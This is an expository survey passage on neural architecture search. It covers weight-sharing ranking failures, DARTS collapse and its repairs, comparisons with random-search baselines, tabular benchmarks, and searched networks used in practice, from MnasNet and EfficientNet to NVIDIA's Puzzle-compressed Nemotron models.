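### Poor rank agreement

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested the ranking assumption in search spaces small enough for them to find the true order. In one space of 32 recurrent cells, they trained each cell alone ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then trained all 32 with shared weights, using one randomly chosen cell for each batch. Over ten such runs, Kendall's tau between the shared-weight ranking and the true one averaged −0.004, and the highest value was 0.282.

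The test on convolutional cells used NAS-Bench-101, which stores the accuracy of every architecture in its space. Kendall's tau between the supernet's ranking and the benchmark's was 0.441 for the smallest cells and fell to 0.195 for cells with seven nodes, where more architectures share each weight. At 0.195, the supernet orders a pair of architectures correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

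Yu and colleagues tested whether this harmed the search by giving the ENAS controller the stored accuracies instead of the shared-weight scores. The average accuracy of the cells it found rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, which is good evidence that the scores, not the controller, were the problem.

Bender's near-perfect ordering does not necessarily contradict other results. Bender's team trained the supernet differently, randomly dropping operations. They also sampled architectures evenly across the range of scores, so the sample included many poor architectures that are easy to tell from good ones.

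Supernet rankings are also unstable, so a search that stops at an arbitrary point picks its architecture partly by chance. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) scored 10,000 architectures with one supernet, trained it for another tenth of an epoch and scored them again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.547, which means nearly a quarter of all pairs changed order. In one run in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), agreement with the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs.

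Yu's team left DARTS out of the ranking test because it never scores separate architectures during search. *SGAS* (2019) compared rankings from DARTS's search phase with those from the final evaluation and found a tau of 0.16 for first-order DARTS and −0.29 for second-order DARTS.

### Collapse to skip connections

DARTS also had its own problem of sometimes selecting poor operations. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran it on smaller versions of its original search space, which should have been easier. In one, each edge could be either a 3-by-3 separable convolution or a skip connection. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere, so the resulting network had few weights and poor accuracy. In another, the choice was between the convolution and an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS picked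 the noise for five of the eight operations in the main cell.

The supernet's validation error kept falling in these runs, so the optimization was working. In a space of only 81 architectures, all of which Zela's team had already trained, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. The $\alpha$ values were overfitting to the validation data.

### Sharp minima and the final cut

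Zela and colleagues found a warning sign in the curvature of the validation loss. They computed its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\alpha$. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply. Moving a distance $d$ from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$.

During DARTS searches, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to the architecture parameters grew as the selected architectures got worse. Across 24 architectures from one search space, its correlation with final test error was 0.867.

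Curvature matters because the final cut changes the architecture a lot. If an edge's mixture is 40% convolution, 35% skip connection and 25% pooling, the cut removes operations that made up 60% of it. Zela's team measured accuracy before and after the cut, keeping the supernet's weights, and found that it never fell much when $\lambda$ was low but could fall a great deal when $\lambda$ was high. The final network trains from scratch and can recover from such a drop, so the drop alone does not explain the higher final error.

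The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is an imperfect test. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) adds random noise during the search. With this method, $\lambda$ rose clearly in two of Zela's search spaces, yet the architectures from the last epoch beat those from one of Zela's fixes. Stopping the search when $\lambda$ rose would have rejected good networks.

### Repairs

Zela's simplest fix is to stop the search early. The search tracks $\lambda$, averaged over several epochs. If this average rises by more than a third in five epochs, the search stops and returns the architecture from before the rise. RobustDARTS instead runs four searches with different amounts of regularization on the weights, retrains the four resulting architectures briefly and keeps the best. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors, with every method allowed four searches.

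| Choices on each edge | DARTS | Early stopping | RobustDARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% |
| Convolution, skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% |
| Convolution, noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% |

On the full DARTS space, RobustDARTS had about the same error as DARTS on CIFAR-10 (2.95% against 2.91%), the dataset on which Liu's team had developed DARTS. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it cut the error from 20.6% to 18.0%. But random search with shared weights beat every repaired version of DARTS in two of the four small spaces on CIFAR-100. Adding noise also helped. In a search on ImageNet, *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for standard DARTS.

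*Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) trains the supernet one path at a time instead of mixing operations. Each training step draws one operation per layer at random and updates only that path, and the architecture search starts after training ends. Parallel operations have less chance to adapt to each other, there is no dropout rate to tune, and no mixture has to be reduced to a single architecture. But Yu's team trained the supernets in their ranking test in essentially the same way, so single-path sampling does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

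*Once-for-All*, by Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), removes the need to retrain the chosen network. It trains the largest network first and then gradually trains smaller versions inside it, with smaller filters, fewer layers and fewer channels, using the large network's outputs as a guide. The result contains more than $10^{19}$ networks, and a developer can pick one to suit a particular phone or chip and use it with the shared weights unchanged. A candidate's accuracy under shared weights is the accuracy the developer gets, so the ranking assumption is no longer needed. The best network within a common limit for mobile devices, 600 million multiply-add operations per image, reached 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The method works for networks that differ mainly in size, where a small network can be a trimmed copy of a large one.

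### Choosing attention types in language models

Differentiable search returned in 2026 for a narrower problem, choosing which kind of attention each layer of a hybrid model should use. In a standard transformer, every token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid models keep this full attention in some layers and use kinds that need less computation in others.

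*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the type of attention to use in each layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 36 layers. Each layer can use full attention, attention to the last 512 tokens, or linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. As in DARTS, the search mixes the three options with softmax weights. One layer stays fixed, which leaves $3^{35}$, or about $5 \times 10^{16}$, possible models.

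Unlike DARTS, DASH freezes all the model's weights during the search and adjusts only the 105 numbers that set the mixtures, so the weights cannot adapt to the mixture. The loss penalizes differences from the original model's predictions and the use of compute-intensive attention. The search also gradually sharpens the softmax, so that each layer is already close to a single choice before the final selection. Liu's team had suggested the same remedy for DARTS.

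One search takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU and uses 12.3 million tokens. Preparing the linear layers takes another 100 million tokens, and training the finished hybrid takes 600 million. The table gives scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. The budget is the number of full-attention layers, with each window layer counted as an eighth of a full-attention layer.

| Budget | Fixed, uniform pattern | Best earlier selection method | DASH |
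|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.1 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| 9 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| 18 | 80.3 | 90.6 | 91.4 |

Choosing the layers well matters a great deal, but earlier methods, which mostly score layers separately, already got most of the benefit. DASH improved on them by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Its main advantage over Jet-Nemotron, an earlier family of hybrid models found by architecture search, is that its search used fewer tokens than Jet-Nemotron's 200 billion.

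DASH still depends on a version of the ranking assumption. The final training changes all the weights, so the pattern that is best before this training must still be among the best afterwards. Chen and colleagues ran the RULER tests on texts of 4,096 tokens, but hybrid attention saves the most on much longer texts.

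## Testing architecture search against random search

An architecture search can produce an accurate network for reasons that have little to do with the search. Almost every network in the search space may be good, the training recipe may be better than in earlier papers, or the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights) may have been lucky. To isolate the search's contribution, researchers run a control in which they draw networks at random from the same space and train them with the same recipe and budget. They repeat both the search and the control over several seeds.

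Random sampling measures the average accuracy of networks drawn at random from the search space, which is what the space and the training recipe deliver without any search. Random search is a harder test because it keeps the best of many random networks, using as much computation as the method being tested. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reports that one of its weight-sharing searches takes roughly as much computation as training 15 to 30 random networks.

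Suppose a new method reaches 97.2% accuracy and an older one reaches 96.8%. If random networks average 97.1% with the new method's search space and training recipe but 96.3% with the older method's, then the older search improved on random networks by 0.5 percentage points and the new search by only 0.1.

Early searches took thousands of GPU-days, so few teams ran a proper control. Real's comparison of evolution, reinforcement learning and random search was an exception. Weight sharing meant searches needed far less compute, but the baselines stayed weak. The ENAS baseline was a single random architecture, and the DARTS baseline was the best of 8 random architectures on Penn Treebank and of 24 on CIFAR-10.

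### Stronger random baselines

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested two more efficient versions of random search, giving them about as much computation as DARTS. The first used ASHA, an early-stopping method from hyperparameter tuning, to evaluate more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and 700 on CIFAR-10. The second trained a supernet with shared weights on one random architecture per batch, used those weights to score thousands of random architectures, and retrained the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this second search four times and kept the best of the four winners, as the DARTS team had done.

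| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of DARTS's apparent lead over random search came from the weak baseline. But the random search results also depended on luck. With new seeds, the shared-weights version reached a perplexity of 56.5 on Penn Treebank, slightly worse than early stopping. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, so the figure in the table is the best of the six. Li and Talwalkar had also tried several settings for the supernet before choosing one. DARTS may therefore have kept a small advantage on CIFAR-10.

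Short training runs were a poor guide to the final result. In the DARTS rerun, the cell that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced search methods at leading conferences since 2018. Six had released code for both the search and the final training, one for the final training only, and five for neither. None gave the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 exactly.

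Yu and colleagues tested three architecture searches against random sampling. They ran each search with ten seeds, retrained the ten resulting cells and compared them with ten random ones. On Penn Treebank, the random cells averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, which uses a learned predictor of performance to guide its search. On CIFAR-10, the random cells averaged 96.4% accuracy, and the cells from the three searches averaged 96.6% to 96.9%.

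On CIFAR-10, ENAS (p = 0.01) and NAO (p below 0.01) significantly beat random sampling in the paper's own tests, so its conclusion that none of the methods did so is too strong for that dataset. The gains were small, at about 0.4 points each, and a single random cell is a weak baseline for a search that uses far more compute.

### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they ran the search eight times, trained the eight resulting networks, and trained eight random networks from the same space with the same recipe. Because the methods used different spaces and recipes, Yang's team compared them by relative improvement over the random average:

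$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

Here $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. A method called CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 0.69 percentage points, with an $RI$ of 0.74. These figures imply that the random networks averaged about 93.2% and the searched ones about 93.9%. CNAS therefore had the best search by this measure, but its networks were about three points less accurate than an average random network from the DARTS space trained with the DARTS recipe.

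| Method | $RI$ on CIFAR-10 | Lowest $RI$ on any dataset | Highest $RI$ on any dataset | Datasets where it beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 0.74% | −2.48% | 0.74% | 1 of 5 |
| PDARTS | 0.52% | 0.20% | 1.20% | 5 of 5 |
| NAO | 0.44% | −2.05% | 0.44% | 1 of 5 |
| StacNAS | 0.43% | −0.16% | 2.87% | 4 of 5 |
| DARTS | 0.32% | −0.13% | 0.32% | 4 of 5 |
| MANAS | 0.18% | −0.20% | 1.48% | 4 of 5 |
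| ENAS | 0.01% | −3.44% | 0.67% | 4 of 5 |
| NSGANET | −0.48% | −0.48% | 2.00% | 4 of 5 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched networks were worse than random ones, and the median improvement was 0.24%. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random networks on all five datasets. CNAS led on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random on the other four. Yang and colleagues suspect that such reversals happen because developers tuned most of the methods on CIFAR-10.

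The training recipe affected accuracy far more than the search method did. Yang's team took eight random networks from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 in ten ways. The simplest recipe was plain training for 600 epochs, and the most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs with wider layers, cutout, automatically chosen image distortions and other additions. These two recipes differed in accuracy by more than three percentage points, over four times the best gain from any search on that dataset. (Wider layers are strictly an architectural change, but people chose them by hand and applied them to every network.) With the most elaborate recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

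The DARTS search space left little room for search to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from it with the standard recipe. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The 97.24% reported in the DARTS paper is within one standard deviation of that mean. Replacing the operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain 11-by-11 convolutions, lowered the average by only 0.18 points, so most of the accuracy came from the hand-designed layout around the operations.

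When differences are this small, the random seed can change how networks rank. Retraining 32 networks with a new seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs.

### Randomly wired networks

Random networks may perform well in the DARTS space because wiring hardly matters, or because people had already restricted the wiring to good patterns. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues tested these explanations with much less restricted wiring in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019). Their best method places 32 nodes in a ring and links each to its four nearest neighbours. It then redirects each link to a random node with probability 0.75. Data flow from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a convolution and passes on the result. A full network stacks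 several of these graphs.

Xie's team trained five such networks on ImageNet at a size suited to mobile phones and reported all five instead of picking the best. They averaged 74.7% accuracy, ranging from 74.4% to 75.0%. NASNet-A had reached 74.0% at about that size, DARTS 73.1% and the best AmoebaNet 75.7%. The hand-designed MobileNet v2 had also reached 74.7%. Among much larger networks, the random ones averaged 81.6%, compared with 82.7% for NASNet-A, but used a third less computation per image and trained for fewer than half as many epochs.

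The rule that generated the wiring affected accuracy more than the random variation between networks generated by the same rule. In shorter training runs, the standard deviation among networks from the same rule was typically 0.2 to 0.4 points, while average accuracy for different rules ranged from 70.7% to 73.8%. Xie and colleagues chose the rule's parameters by trial and error, so even these networks were partly designed by people. In their view, NASNet's designers did something similar by fixing how a cell's parts could connect, which would explain why sophisticated searches had so little advantage over random search in that space.

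### A checklist and tables of trained networks

Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter turned complaints about earlier papers into a checklist in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019). It asks researchers to release their code for both the search and the final training. Methods being compared should use the same search space and training recipe as well as the same dataset. Experiments should include random baselines, repeated runs and tests that remove one component at a time. Papers should also report how their authors tuned the search method and how long the whole process took. No tuning time was reported for any of the eight methods in Yang's study.

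Few groups would have enough computing power for these experiments if each one required training thousands of networks. Tabular benchmarks solved this problem by publishing the results of training every network in a small search space once. A search algorithm can then look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training the network.

NAS-Bench-101, published in 2019, covers cells with at most seven nodes and nine connections, built from two kinds of convolution and one kind of pooling. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that each of the 423,624 architectures was trained on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length. These roughly 5.1 million training runs took 120 TPU-years, according to one survey. The benchmark stores each architecture's training, validation and test accuracy, number of parameters and training time. The repeated runs also add realistic noise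 to simulated searches.

*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) has a smaller search space than NAS-Bench-101, with 15,625 cells formed by choosing one of five operations for each of six connections ($5^6$). It covers three image datasets and records results after every epoch. It also suits weight-sharing methods, many of which do not work directly on NAS-Bench-101.

These tables also show how far a search falls short of the best network in its space. On NAS-Bench-101, picking the best of 2,000 random networks gives an average test accuracy of 93.66%, while a perfect choice would give 94.18%, according to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). A better method could therefore beat random search, but weight-sharing methods mostly did not. The best cell from ten ENAS runs by Yu's team ranked 96,939th, and ten random draws had a 93% chance of including a better one. When ENAS used the stored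 accuracies instead of shared weights, its best cell ranked 4,610th, and ten random draws had a 10% chance of beating it. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) likewise found that weight sharing rarely gave a significant advantage over random search on this benchmark.

The tables, however, contain only small convolutional networks for image classification, and a search can find only networks that their makers trained. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that these limits kept most later research in the same narrow setting.

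### Does search win in larger spaces?

Defenders of architecture search reply that good results from random search reflect a well-designed search space. White and colleagues note that random search does especially well in highly engineered spaces, where a large share of the architectures are strong. No search method can improve on it much in such spaces, but one should help more in a space with many bad networks.

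Some results favor architecture search over random search. In a 2019 search for small networks that label every pixel of an image, *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* compared 20 architectures from a trained controller with 20 random ones. The controller's architectures scored reliably higher, including after longer training.

*einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) defined a far larger search space with a grammar, a set of rules that expand a symbol into smaller parts until only basic operations remain. A convolution, for example, becomes three steps that cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by a weight matrix, and reassemble the image. The same rules can produce ResNets, transformers and networks that nobody has tried. The search mutates a network by picking a point in its expansion and regrowing everything below it at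 random.

Ericsson's team tested einspace on Unseen NAS, eight classification datasets that earlier methods had not been tuned on. The tasks include adding three handwritten digits and predicting the result of a chess game from a position. The table shows average accuracy across all eight datasets.

| Search space | Random search | Other searches in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 80.4% | PC-DARTS 80.3%, DrNAS 78.8% |
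| Bonsai-Net | 49.4% | Bonsai-Net 80.4% |
| einspace | 59.8% | Evolution from random networks 63.7%, evolution from ResNet-18 78.2% |

Bonsai-Net, which starts with a large network and prunes it, beat random search in its own search space by 31 points, the clearest evidence that architecture search can outperform random search. In the DARTS space, random search still did as well as the specialized methods.

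The einspace result is less clear. With 1,000 networks each, evolution from random networks beat random search by four points on average, but it was ahead on only three of the eight datasets, and most of the lead came from two digit-arithmetic tasks. Evolution did much better when it started from ResNet-18, a hand-designed network that scores 72.6% unmodified. It improved on ResNet-18 on all eight datasets, but its average was still lower than random search's in the narrower DARTS space. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026), which extends einspace to models that process sequences, also reports that results vary considerably between search runs.

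NAS-Bench-360 covers ten tasks, including audio tagging, heart recordings and a fluid-flow equation. In the results that Jeong and colleagues compile, a DARTS variant beat a standard Wide ResNet on seven of the ten tasks, but on seven it also lost to a network that experts had designed for that task. Both baselines were designed by people, so these results don't show whether the variant beats random search.

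Jeong's team also had a language model design a network for each task and then turn it into a search space, with several alternatives for each part. In single runs, regularized evolution in these spaces found a better network than the model's original on 15 of 17 tasks from the two benchmarks.

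## Searched architectures that were used in practice

The comparisons with random search mostly concerned small differences in accuracy. Developers who run networks on phones or servers also care about speed and memory, and most of the searched networks that became widely used were found by searches that took these into account.

### Networks for phones

Researchers had usually estimated speed by counting multiply-add operations, which is a poor guide. The mobile version of NASNet-A needs 564 million of them per image and the hand-designed MobileNet 575 million, but on a Pixel phone NASNet-A takes 183 milliseconds and MobileNet 113. *MnasNet* (2018), a Google paper, therefore describes a search that ran every candidate on real phones. Its reward combines accuracy with latency, the time needed to process one image:

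$$ACC(m) \times \left[\frac{LAT(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

Here $ACC(m)$ and $LAT(m)$ are the accuracy and latency of network $m$, and $T$ is the target latency. If a network's latency is 10% over the target, its score is multiplied by $1.1^{-0.07} \approx 0.993$, a loss of about 0.7%. A network with 75% accuracy would need about half a percentage point more accuracy to make up for that.

The Google team chose the exponent −0.07 because doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Since $1.05 \times 2^{-0.07} \approx 1$, a typical network gets about the same score as a typical one that is twice as slow, so one search can find good networks at several speeds. They also tried a much harsher rule, with an exponent of −1 above the target latency and no reward for being below it. Exceeding the target by 10% then lowers the score by 9%, and the search concentrated on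 fast networks.

The search used NASNet's controller and trained about 8,000 networks for five epochs each on ImageNet, which took 4.5 days on 64 TPUs. Researchers designed the search space around MobileNetV2, the hand-designed successor to MobileNet. In each block, the controller could change MobileNetV2's number of layers by at most one and its number of filters by at most 25%. It also chose each block's convolution type, filter size and skip connections. The table shows the effects of the reward and the search space separately.

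| Network | Reward | Search space | Latency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | – | Designed by hand | 75 ms | 72.0% |
| NASNet-A | Accuracy | NASNet cells | 183 ms | 74.0% |
| Search with new reward only | Accuracy and latency | NASNet cells | 100 ms | 72.0% |
| MnasNet-A1 | Accuracy and latency | Based on MobileNetV2 | 78 ms | 75.2% |

With the new reward alone, the search found a network that was as accurate as MobileNetV2 but a third slower. The search beat MobileNetV2 only after people rebuilt the search space around MobileNetV2's design. Part of the gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed module that strengthens or weakens whole channels depending on the image. A search without this module reached 74.5% accuracy at 77 milliseconds, so the module accounts for about 0.7 of the 3.2 points by which MnasNet-A1 beat MobileNetV2. The paper has no random-search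 baseline, so it is unclear how much the controller contributed within the new space.

According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), further search and manual changes turned MnasNet-A1 into the larger of MobileNetV3's two versions. The algorithm from *NetAdapt* (2018) first trimmed the network automatically. At each step, it proposes several ways to make layers narrower, trains each briefly, and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy relative to the running time it saves. The designers then reworked the slowest layers by hand, in ways the search space did not allow. Moving one layer at the end of the network to a point where it processes far less data made two others unnecessary and saved 7 milliseconds. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2 milliseconds.

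MobileNetV3-Large matched MnasNet-A1's accuracy of 75.2% and took 51 milliseconds instead of 71. The two manual changes account for 9 of the 20 milliseconds saved. For the smaller version, the team ran a new search with the latency exponent in the reward set to −0.15, because accuracy rises faster with latency in small networks. With this exponent, exceeding the target latency by 10% lowers the reward by 1.4%.

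Changing the search space also helped in object detection. In *MobileDets* (2020), a search limited to MobileNetV2's type of layer produced a model that beat a hand-made baseline by 1.6 points of mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for the task. Searching a space with more types of layer added another 1.6 points.

### EfficientNet's scaling rule

In EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published in 2019, the search designed only the smallest network in the family. It used MnasNet's search space and a similar reward, with the number of operations in place of latency. Tan and Le then enlarged this base network with a rule they had devised themselves:

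$$\text{depth} \times 1.2^{\phi}, \qquad \text{width} \times 1.1^{\phi}, \qquad \text{image resolution} \times 1.15^{\phi}$$

Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution. Raising $\phi$ by 1 therefore multiplies computation by $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.92$, close to the doubling that Tan and Le wanted. They found the factors 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 with a small grid search on the base network. At $\phi = 3$, the network is 1.73 times as deep as the base network and 1.33 times as wide, takes images with 1.52 times the resolution, and needs about 7 times the computation.

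EfficientNet's base network reached about 77% accuracy on ImageNet, and its largest version reached about 84%. The scaling rule also improved hand-designed MobileNets and ResNets, so EfficientNet's success did not come from the searched base network alone. Hand-designed networks later matched EfficientNet.

### An activation function and data augmentation

Some searches produced a part that developers could add to almost any network. In 2017, Google researchers searched for activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers, by combining elementary operations. Their best-known result is Swish:

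$$\text{swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Swish returns nearly the input itself for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. MobileNetV3 uses a version that avoids $\sigma$, which is slow to compute on phones. Many language models use Swish under the name SiLU. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand, so the search drew attention to a good function but did not discover it.

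AutoAugment, published by another Google team in 2018, searched for policies for altering training images. A policy consists of pairs of operations, such as rotating an image and then changing its contrast, each with its own probability and strength. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chose the policies, and small networks trained on reduced datasets served as a proxy for evaluating them. The policies improved accuracy on several datasets, and developers could reuse them without repeating the search.

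A year later, an overlapping team replaced this search with RandAugment. It picks $N$ operations at random for each image and applies them all with the same strength $M$, so a developer can tune both numbers with a small grid search. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with either method, and the largest EfficientNet reached 85.0% with RandAugment and 84.4% with AutoAugment. The team also found that larger networks and datasets need stronger alterations. They could not have seen this on AutoAugment's small proxy, which helps explain how a much simpler method could match it.

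### Puzzle

Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so the architecture searches of 2025 and 2026 mostly modified existing models. NVIDIA published many of these searches. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for turning a trained "parent" model into a faster "child".

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Puzzle offers six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, including keeping the original, using a smaller version or leaving the part out. That makes 54 combinations per layer and, for the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, $54^{80}$ or about $10^{138}$ possible models.

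Puzzle first trains each smaller replacement part to reproduce the output of the original part, given the parent model's own input to that layer. The replacements can be trained in parallel. Puzzle then puts one replacement at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures how far the parent's predictions shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Engineers also measure each replacement's running time and memory use on the target hardware.

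The choice of one alternative per layer is then a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if layer $i$ uses alternative $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $s_{ij}$ for the shift in predictions, $t_{ij}$ for running time and $m_{ij}$ for memory, the problem is

$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}x_{ij} \le t_{\max}, \quad \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}x_{ij} \le m_{\max}, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

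Time and memory depend on how many requests the model handles at once, so Puzzle solves the problem for several batch sizes.

Suppose a model has two layers, and each takes 4 milliseconds in full, 2 when reduced and 0 when skipped. Reducing the first layer shifts the predictions by 0.02, and skipping it shifts them by 0.05. For the second layer, the figures are 0.10 and 0.60. If the model must run within 4 milliseconds, reducing both layers shifts the predictions by a total of 0.12, but skipping the first and keeping the second in full shifts them by only 0.05. A solver finds such uneven solutions for 80 layers within seconds.

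Finally, the whole child model is trained to match the parent's predictions, a process called distillation. For Nemotron-51B, a child of Llama-3.1-70B, this took 45 billion tokens, compared with over 15 trillion for training the parent. The child kept 98.4% of the parent's accuracy and generated 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second on each GPU, depending on the lengths of the input and output.

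Puzzle adds up shifts measured one layer at a time, so it can miss the damage that two changes do together when each is harmless alone. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, reduced this problem by compressing the model in three stages, with distillation and new layer scores after each one. The average over ten benchmarks was 69.05, against 68.48 for compression in a single step, so the interactions mattered only slightly.

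### Nemotron models from July and October 2026

Nemotron-3-Super, the parent of the July model, is a mixture-of-experts model that also contains Mamba layers, which store earlier text in a state of fixed size. The search set how many experts each token uses in each layer (4 to 18, down from 22 in every layer of the parent) and how wide the experts are. The developers themselves decided to shrink all the Mamba states by a quarter and leave the attention layers unchanged.

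On a server with eight GPUs that had to give each user 100 tokens per second, the child's total output was 2.03 times the parent's. (The paper's text gives 2.18, which does not match the throughput figures in its table.) Both models can also predict several tokens at once, and with this feature on, the ratio fell to about 1.5. Memory savings mattered more for very long inputs, where one GPU could handle eight requests of a million tokens each instead of one.

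The October model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), was found with a different search method, Star Elastic. Like DARTS, it uses gradient descent to adjust a weighted mixture of the options for each layer, here the number of experts and their width. A penalty keeps the total parameter count near a budget derived from the available memory. The search converged within the first 8 billion of 120 billion distillation tokens, and the whole process took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 340 GPU-days.

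| Child | Parent's parameters | Child's parameters | Average score, parent to child | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle | 120.7 billion | 75.3 billion | 71.93 to 70.74 (98.3% kept) | 2.03 times the parent's |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 120 billion | 74 billion | 57.58 to 54.74 (95.1% kept) | 84 tokens per second on an RTX Spark computer |

The benchmarks differ, so the two rows do not show which search worked better. Bolt's scores also predate its final training and its quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Quantization reduced Bolt's size far more than the search did. The search removed 38% of the parameters, and storing most of the rest in about 2 bits each then shrank the model from 148 to 22 gigabytes. NVIDIA has released the weights of both models, but this does not show how many people run them.

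### Jet-Nemotron and Nemotron-Flash

Gu, Hu and colleagues (*Jet-Nemotron*, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and replaced full attention in all but two of its 28 layers. They trained a supernet to find which layers most needed full attention, compared existing types of linear attention, and designed a new type, JetBlock, by hand. They then ran a grid search over nine combinations of the number and size of attention heads. All nine used the same amount of memory for earlier tokens, and that amount largely determines speed on long texts.

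JetBlock builds on Gated DeltaNet, the existing type with the best results overall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gated DeltaNet scored 55.6%, JetBlock 56.3%, and JetBlock after the grid search 58.1%. The plain grid search therefore improved the score more than the new design did, partly because it found a configuration with more parameters that ran at the same speed.

Jet-Nemotron-2B generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B with inputs of 64,000 tokens. It is 12 times as fast as its parent model and scores 60.8% on MMLU, compared with the parent's 59.5%. Most of the speed comes from using linear attention almost everywhere, which people chose to do before the search began. The search and design stages took 10,168 GPU-hours, or 424 GPU-days, more than the 340 GPU-days needed to train the final model.

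In *Nemotron-Flash*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used regularized evolution to arrange attention, Mamba2 and DeltaNet (a kind of linear attention) within a latency limit. They trained the resulting design from scratch, whereas Jet-Nemotron started from a trained model. Each candidate was trained on 10 billion tokens, which took two hours on 32 GPUs, or about 2.7 GPU-days. In a check on several architectures, perplexity after short training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with perplexity after full training.

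The searched model averaged 51.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 50.4% for a plain DeltaNet model of about the same speed. A second search, limited to 500 million parameters, found a model with a perplexity of 23.06, compared with 23.37 for a simple alternation of DeltaNet and Mamba2. The team also changed the training recipe to rescale the weights after every step, which raised common-sense accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points on three other models, more than the searched model's 0.6-point lead over DeltaNet.

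### Where search succeeded

Most of these searches optimized a target that engineers could measure, such as latency or memory, used a small search space, and started from a trained parent or a good human design. Including latency in the reward did not guarantee success, since the search over NASNet cells did so and still did worse than MobileNetV2. Some successful searches optimized only prediction quality, including those that produced AutoAugment and the Evolved Transformer, the latter used in Google's chatbot Meena.

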